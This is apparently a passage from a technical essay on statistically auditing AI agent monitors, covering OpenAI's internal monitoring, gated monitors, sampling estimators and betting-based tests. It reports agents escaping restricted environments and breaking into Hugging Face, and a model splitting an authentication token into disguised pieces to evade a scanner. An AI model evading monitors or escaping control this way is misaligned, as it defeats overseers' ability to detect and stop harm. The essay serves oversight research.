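OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in roughly this way. By March 2026, a model-based monitor covered 99.9% of their traffic. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it had run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of *trajectories*, the records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. Many of these alerts came from the company's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). No real conversation reached the highest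 level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

These figures measure alerts, not harm. The best evidence about misses comes from a comparison with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as some they had not reported. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If there had been 20 such reports, a monitor that misses 14% of reportable cases would still have about a 5% chance of flagging them all. Employees also report only what they notice, and harm that a busy employee notices is probably easier for a monitor to detect.

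By October 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident began in internal cybersecurity tests where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, so the 99.9% coverage of coding traffic did not help. The new monitors raised an alert when OpenAI replayed the incident, about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, but nobody outside the company has published a check of that result.

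NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the layers of the new system. Lightweight classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews everything they flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't flag. Internal Codex traffic goes straight to the second model. Diario TI explains that OpenAI added the random sample because it is still assessing whether the classifiers catch unknown kinds of misbehaviour.

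The random 5% is a probability sample in which each item has a weight of 20. But a model reviews it, so it can reveal only harm that the classifiers miss and the model catches. To find harm that both miss, a person has to read a sample of what the whole system passed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its ways of evaluating the system, alongside recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming.

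### Checking only the suspicious actions

Having a language model check every action is expensive. Zhang and colleagues reduced the cost with a *gate*, a set of simple rules that selects which actions the model checks. They tuned the rules on earlier failures and tested them on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of which were unsafe.

| | Model checks every action | Gate before tuning | Gate after tuning |
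|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Model checks per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate saved 69% of the tokens and detected 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. In 14 of the 59, the only basis for the detection was that the model provider's safety filter refused to process the record. The researchers counted a refusal as a detection, and without this rule the detection rate would fall to between 55.6% and 72.8%.

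False alarms would be a bigger problem in a company's log, where unsafe sessions are much rarer. If 20 of 2,000 sessions were unsafe, the tuned gate, at the same rates, would flag about 15 unsafe sessions and about 117 safe ones.

Even the model that checked every action missed 15 of the 81 unsafe runs. The results also show why two monitors can't reliably measure each other's misses. The full check detected 66 unsafe runs and the gated version detected 59, including 56 that both detected. *Capture–recapture*, a standard way to estimate a total from two overlapping lists, multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap. This gives 66 × 59/56, or about 70 unsafe runs, compared with the actual 81. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but both versions used the same model, and both missed the same 12 runs. OpenAI's alerts and employee reports may also overlap more than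 independent lists would, for a similar reason.

### Auditing what the machine passed

In the example log, a monitor flags 200 of the 100,000 actions. The staff audit all 200 and find that 30 are harmful. They spend the other 300 audits on a random sample of the 99,800 unflagged actions and find one harmful action. Its weight is 99,800/300, or about 333, so the monitor missed an estimated 333 harmful actions. It caught 30 of an estimated 363, a sensitivity of about 8%. Auditing only the flagged actions would have shown that 15% of the flags were correct, but not how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

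An estimate based on a single finding is imprecise. The 95% interval for the number of harmful actions missed runs from about 8 to 1,840, so the sensitivity could be anywhere between 2% and 78%. If the staff find no harmful action among the 300, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 1,000 missed.

The weekly estimate is unstable. Suppose the monitor really misses 20 harmful actions a week, so its true sensitivity is 60%. In 94% of weeks, the 300 audits find none of the 20, and the estimated sensitivity is 100%. In nearly all the other weeks, they find one, and the estimate is 8%. The staff would have to pool many weeks of audits before the estimate settled near 60%. To show that the monitor misses no more than 30 harmful actions a week on average, they would need about 10,000 audits, or 33 weeks' worth, without finding any harmful actions.

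More harmful trajectories could go undetected at OpenAI's scale. If people read 1,000 trajectories chosen at random from 20 million that a monitor had passed, and all were clean, up to 60,000 harmful ones could remain, which is sixty times the number of moderate-severity alerts.

Some of these audits should cover whole sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, which kept the scanner from detecting it. A monitor that judges one action at a time can approve every step of such a plan, and a human auditor who reviews only one sampled step can approve it too.

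OpenAI responded by monitoring whole trajectories. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses low-severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. An auditor who rates severity by potential impact might rate that miss higher.

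### Correcting the machine's total

Statisticians call this arrangement *two-phase sampling*. In the first phase, a cheap measurement covers the whole log or a large sample of it. In the second, people make the expensive measurement on a smaller sample, and they can use the first-phase results to choose it. The *difference estimator* combines the two:

estimated total = sum of fₖ over the whole log + sum of (yₖ − fₖ)/πₖ over the audited actions

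Here fₖ is the machine's value for action *k*, and yₖ is the auditor's. In the example, which counts harmful actions, *f* is 1 for a flagged action and 0 for any other, so the machine's total is 200. The staff audit every flagged action, so each has a weight of 1, and the 170 flags they reject reduce the total to 30. The harmful action in the random sample adds 333, for an estimate of 363.

This is the same answer as before, but the formula also works when the machine gives a probability or an estimate of damage instead of a flag. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the machine is, because the correction equals, on average, the sum of yₖ − fₖ over the whole log, so the machine's values cancel and leave the true total.

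An accurate machine makes the estimate more precise. Under Poisson sampling, the variance formula given earlier applies with y − f in place of y. A harmful action that the machine valued correctly no longer adds to the variance, and one that it missed adds as much as before. But a false alarm, which would add nothing without the machine, now increases the variance.

With yes-or-no flags and the same inclusion probability for every action, using the machine's flags therefore improves the estimate only if more than half of them are correct. In the example only 30 of 200 are, so using the raw flags would give a worse estimate than ignoring the machine. The staff avoid this by auditing every flagged action, because actions selected with certainty add no sampling error. If they can't audit them all, they can set *f* to 0.15, the share of flags that are correct, for each flagged action. Calibrated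 values like this reduce the expected error.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to a different problem. A company wants to find the best of several chatbots or routing policies, a model scores every transcript, and people review some of them. The paper proves that any method using only the model's scores will, in at least one situation, pick the wrong option at least half the time, however many scores it collects.

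They also prove that simply averaging the human verdicts can give the wrong answer, even with unlimited audits, if the machine's scores influenced which cases people reviewed. The earlier audit of the 500 cases with the highest risk scores had this problem.

### Auditing where people and the machine disagree

The difference estimator's error comes only from actions to which the machine and the auditor assign different values, so audits are most useful where disagreement is likely. Ao and colleagues prove that the best audit probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between the two values, with a minimum rate for every kind of case. This is the earlier square-root rule with the machine's error in place of the harm.

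In one of their simulations, the gap had a variance of 0.25 in half of the cases and 0.05 in the other half. The rule audits the first half √(0.25/0.05), or about 2.24, times as often as the second. In another simulation, a machine score cost 1 unit and an audit 20, and the task was to find the best of four options. The average cost was 1,552 units with a constant audit rate and 809 with the rule. But the options' success rates ranged from 40% to 70%, so almost any audit was informative, which isn't true when harm is rare.

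The rule still helps in the example log. Suppose 10 of the 20 missed actions are among 1,000 that scored just below the monitor's threshold. Under the rule, the staff audit those 1,000 at about ten times the rate of the rest, which takes 27 of the 300 audits. Compared with spreading the audits evenly, this lowers the standard error of the estimated number of missed actions from 81 to 63 and raises the average number the staff find each week from 0.06 to 0.3.

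Applying the rule to the flagged actions would catch less harm. The staff already know that about 15% of flags are correct, so a precise count needs only 24 audits of flagged actions, leaving 476 for unflagged ones. This allocation would reduce the standard error from 81 to 66 without splitting the unflagged actions. But most companies would rather not use it, because the staff would find fewer than four harmful actions a week among the flags instead of 30.

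A low score is only one sign that the machine may be wrong. The auditor can also look for actions on which two monitors disagree, actions by a tool that is new to the monitor, and checks that a safety filter blocked. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the gate skipped two of the numbered browser clicks described earlier and a Python call that wasn't on its keyword list. An auditor who knows of such gaps can put the affected actions in a separate group and sample it heavily. Errors that the machine makes with full confidence show none of these signs, so finding them depends on the minimum rate.

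### Using one week's audits to plan the next

Each week's audits also show where the machine makes mistakes, so the auditor can revise the size measure before the next draw. For example, suppose two groups of unflagged actions have each had 200 audits, with one disagreement between auditor and machine in the first group and none in the second. If the auditor adds half a disagreement and one audit to each group, as in the pilot method described earlier, the estimated disagreement rates are 0.75% and 0.25%. Under the square-root rule, the auditor then samples the first group about 1.7 times as often as the second, which is a suitably mild response to one disagreement.

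These revisions don't bias the estimate as long as the auditor fixes the sizes before drawing the week's sample and stores every inclusion probability. But a group with few audits may yield few findings, and so get a smaller size and even fewer audits the following week. After a few months, the group may get no audits at all, which a minimum rate also prevents.

When combining the weekly estimates, it is safer to weight each week by the size of its log or the number of audits, which don't depend on what the staff found. A common alternative is to give the most precise estimates the most weight, but an auditor has to estimate precision from the sample. A week in which the staff find no missed harm has an estimated standard error of zero, so it would get all the weight and pull the combined estimate towards zero.

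The auditor should also wait until the week's audits are complete. Harmful cases often take longer to judge, so a partly finished batch can make harm look rarer than it is. Ao and colleagues account for late verdicts by widening the interval to allow for every outstanding audit going either way. In the example, each audit of an unflagged action represents 333 actions, so 30 unfinished audits of unflagged actions would add about 10,000 possible harmful actions to the upper bound.

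### Why repeated looks mislead

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample whose size the auditor chose beforehand. Staff who check every week and act as soon as the results look conclusive have many chances to be wrong. With ten evenly spaced looks at accumulating data, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm about 19% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm is certain if an auditor goes on checking forever.

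Stopping early also distorts the estimate. An auditor might read random actions until the first harmful one turns up, then estimate the harmful share as one divided by the number of actions read. If 1% of the actions are harmful, these estimates average about 4.7%, because the few audits that find a harmful action early produce very high estimates.

If an auditor follows a hunch from one harmful refund to the same agent's other payments, those payments' inclusion probabilities are unknown, so the findings can't be used for an estimate.

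An auditor who wants to check the results at any time and stop for any reason can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value. In 1,000 simulations by Ao and colleagues, every interval in a 95% sequence contained the true value 98.8% of the time. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 500 audits of a yes-or-no question, their formula gives an interval about twice as wide for a share near 50%.

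Their version for the human correction is unusable when audits are sparse, because it allows for the largest value that any weighted audit could take. In the example, where humans audited 0.3% of the unflagged actions, the margin after one week exceeds 400 percentage points. The researchers mention that intervals based on the observed variation can be tighter.

### Testing by betting

Zhou and colleagues instead treat the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the system is fine. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes it on the result of each audit. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the claim at the usual 5% error rate whenever the total reaches 20, however often they have checked it. Statisticians call the running total an *e-process*.

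Suppose a company claims that no sizeable group of actions has a harm rate above 1%, and the auditor bets that the rate is 5%. The auditor's stake starts at 1. Each harmful action multiplies it by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96, or 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. If three of the first 47 audits find harm, the stake passes 20 and the auditor can stop.

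The auditor may choose a new group after every result, as long as the auditor draws the action within the group at random. The claim covers every group above a certain size, so the auditor can test any of them. Rejecting the claim shows that at least one group fails the standard, but doesn't estimate how many harmful actions the log contains.

Finding no failures is harder to interpret, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set number of audits. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has completed that many audits. The auditor can therefore stop early after finding a failure, but can't declare a pass until all the audits are done.

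They tested the method on a simulated AI system that answered science questions and had a deliberately built-in weakness in chemistry. An adaptive auditor, a program that learned from each result which questions to try next, found the weakness much more often than an auditor who sampled all known groups equally. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed as few as 15 to 25 observations. When the auditor's strategy was poor, the faulty system often passed the audit.

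The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. People had checked 2,268 of its answers across 28 categories, and agreed with 88% of them overall but only 58% in the worst category. The required standard was 83%. The adaptive auditor again did better than the fixed designs. It sampled the less accurate categories more often, although it had no advance information about which ones they were (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84).

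Harm in an agent log is harder to find than failures this frequent. If a company claims a harm rate of at most 0.01% and the true rate is 0.02%, even the best bet needs roughly 78,000 random audits on average to reach 20 units, which would take the staff in the example three years.

Betting is more practical for showing that a monitor misses little. The auditor bets against the claim that at least 1% of the unflagged actions are harmful. An auditor who stakes everything on a harmless result each time reaches 20 units after about 300 clean audits, the same number of audits as the rule of three requires, but loses all the money if one action is harmful. A more cautious auditor can bet as if the rate were 0.5%, which takes about 595 clean audits, plus about 138 more for each harmful action found. At 300 audits of unflagged actions a week, the staff could finish in two weeks if they find no harm,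 and they could check the running total every evening.
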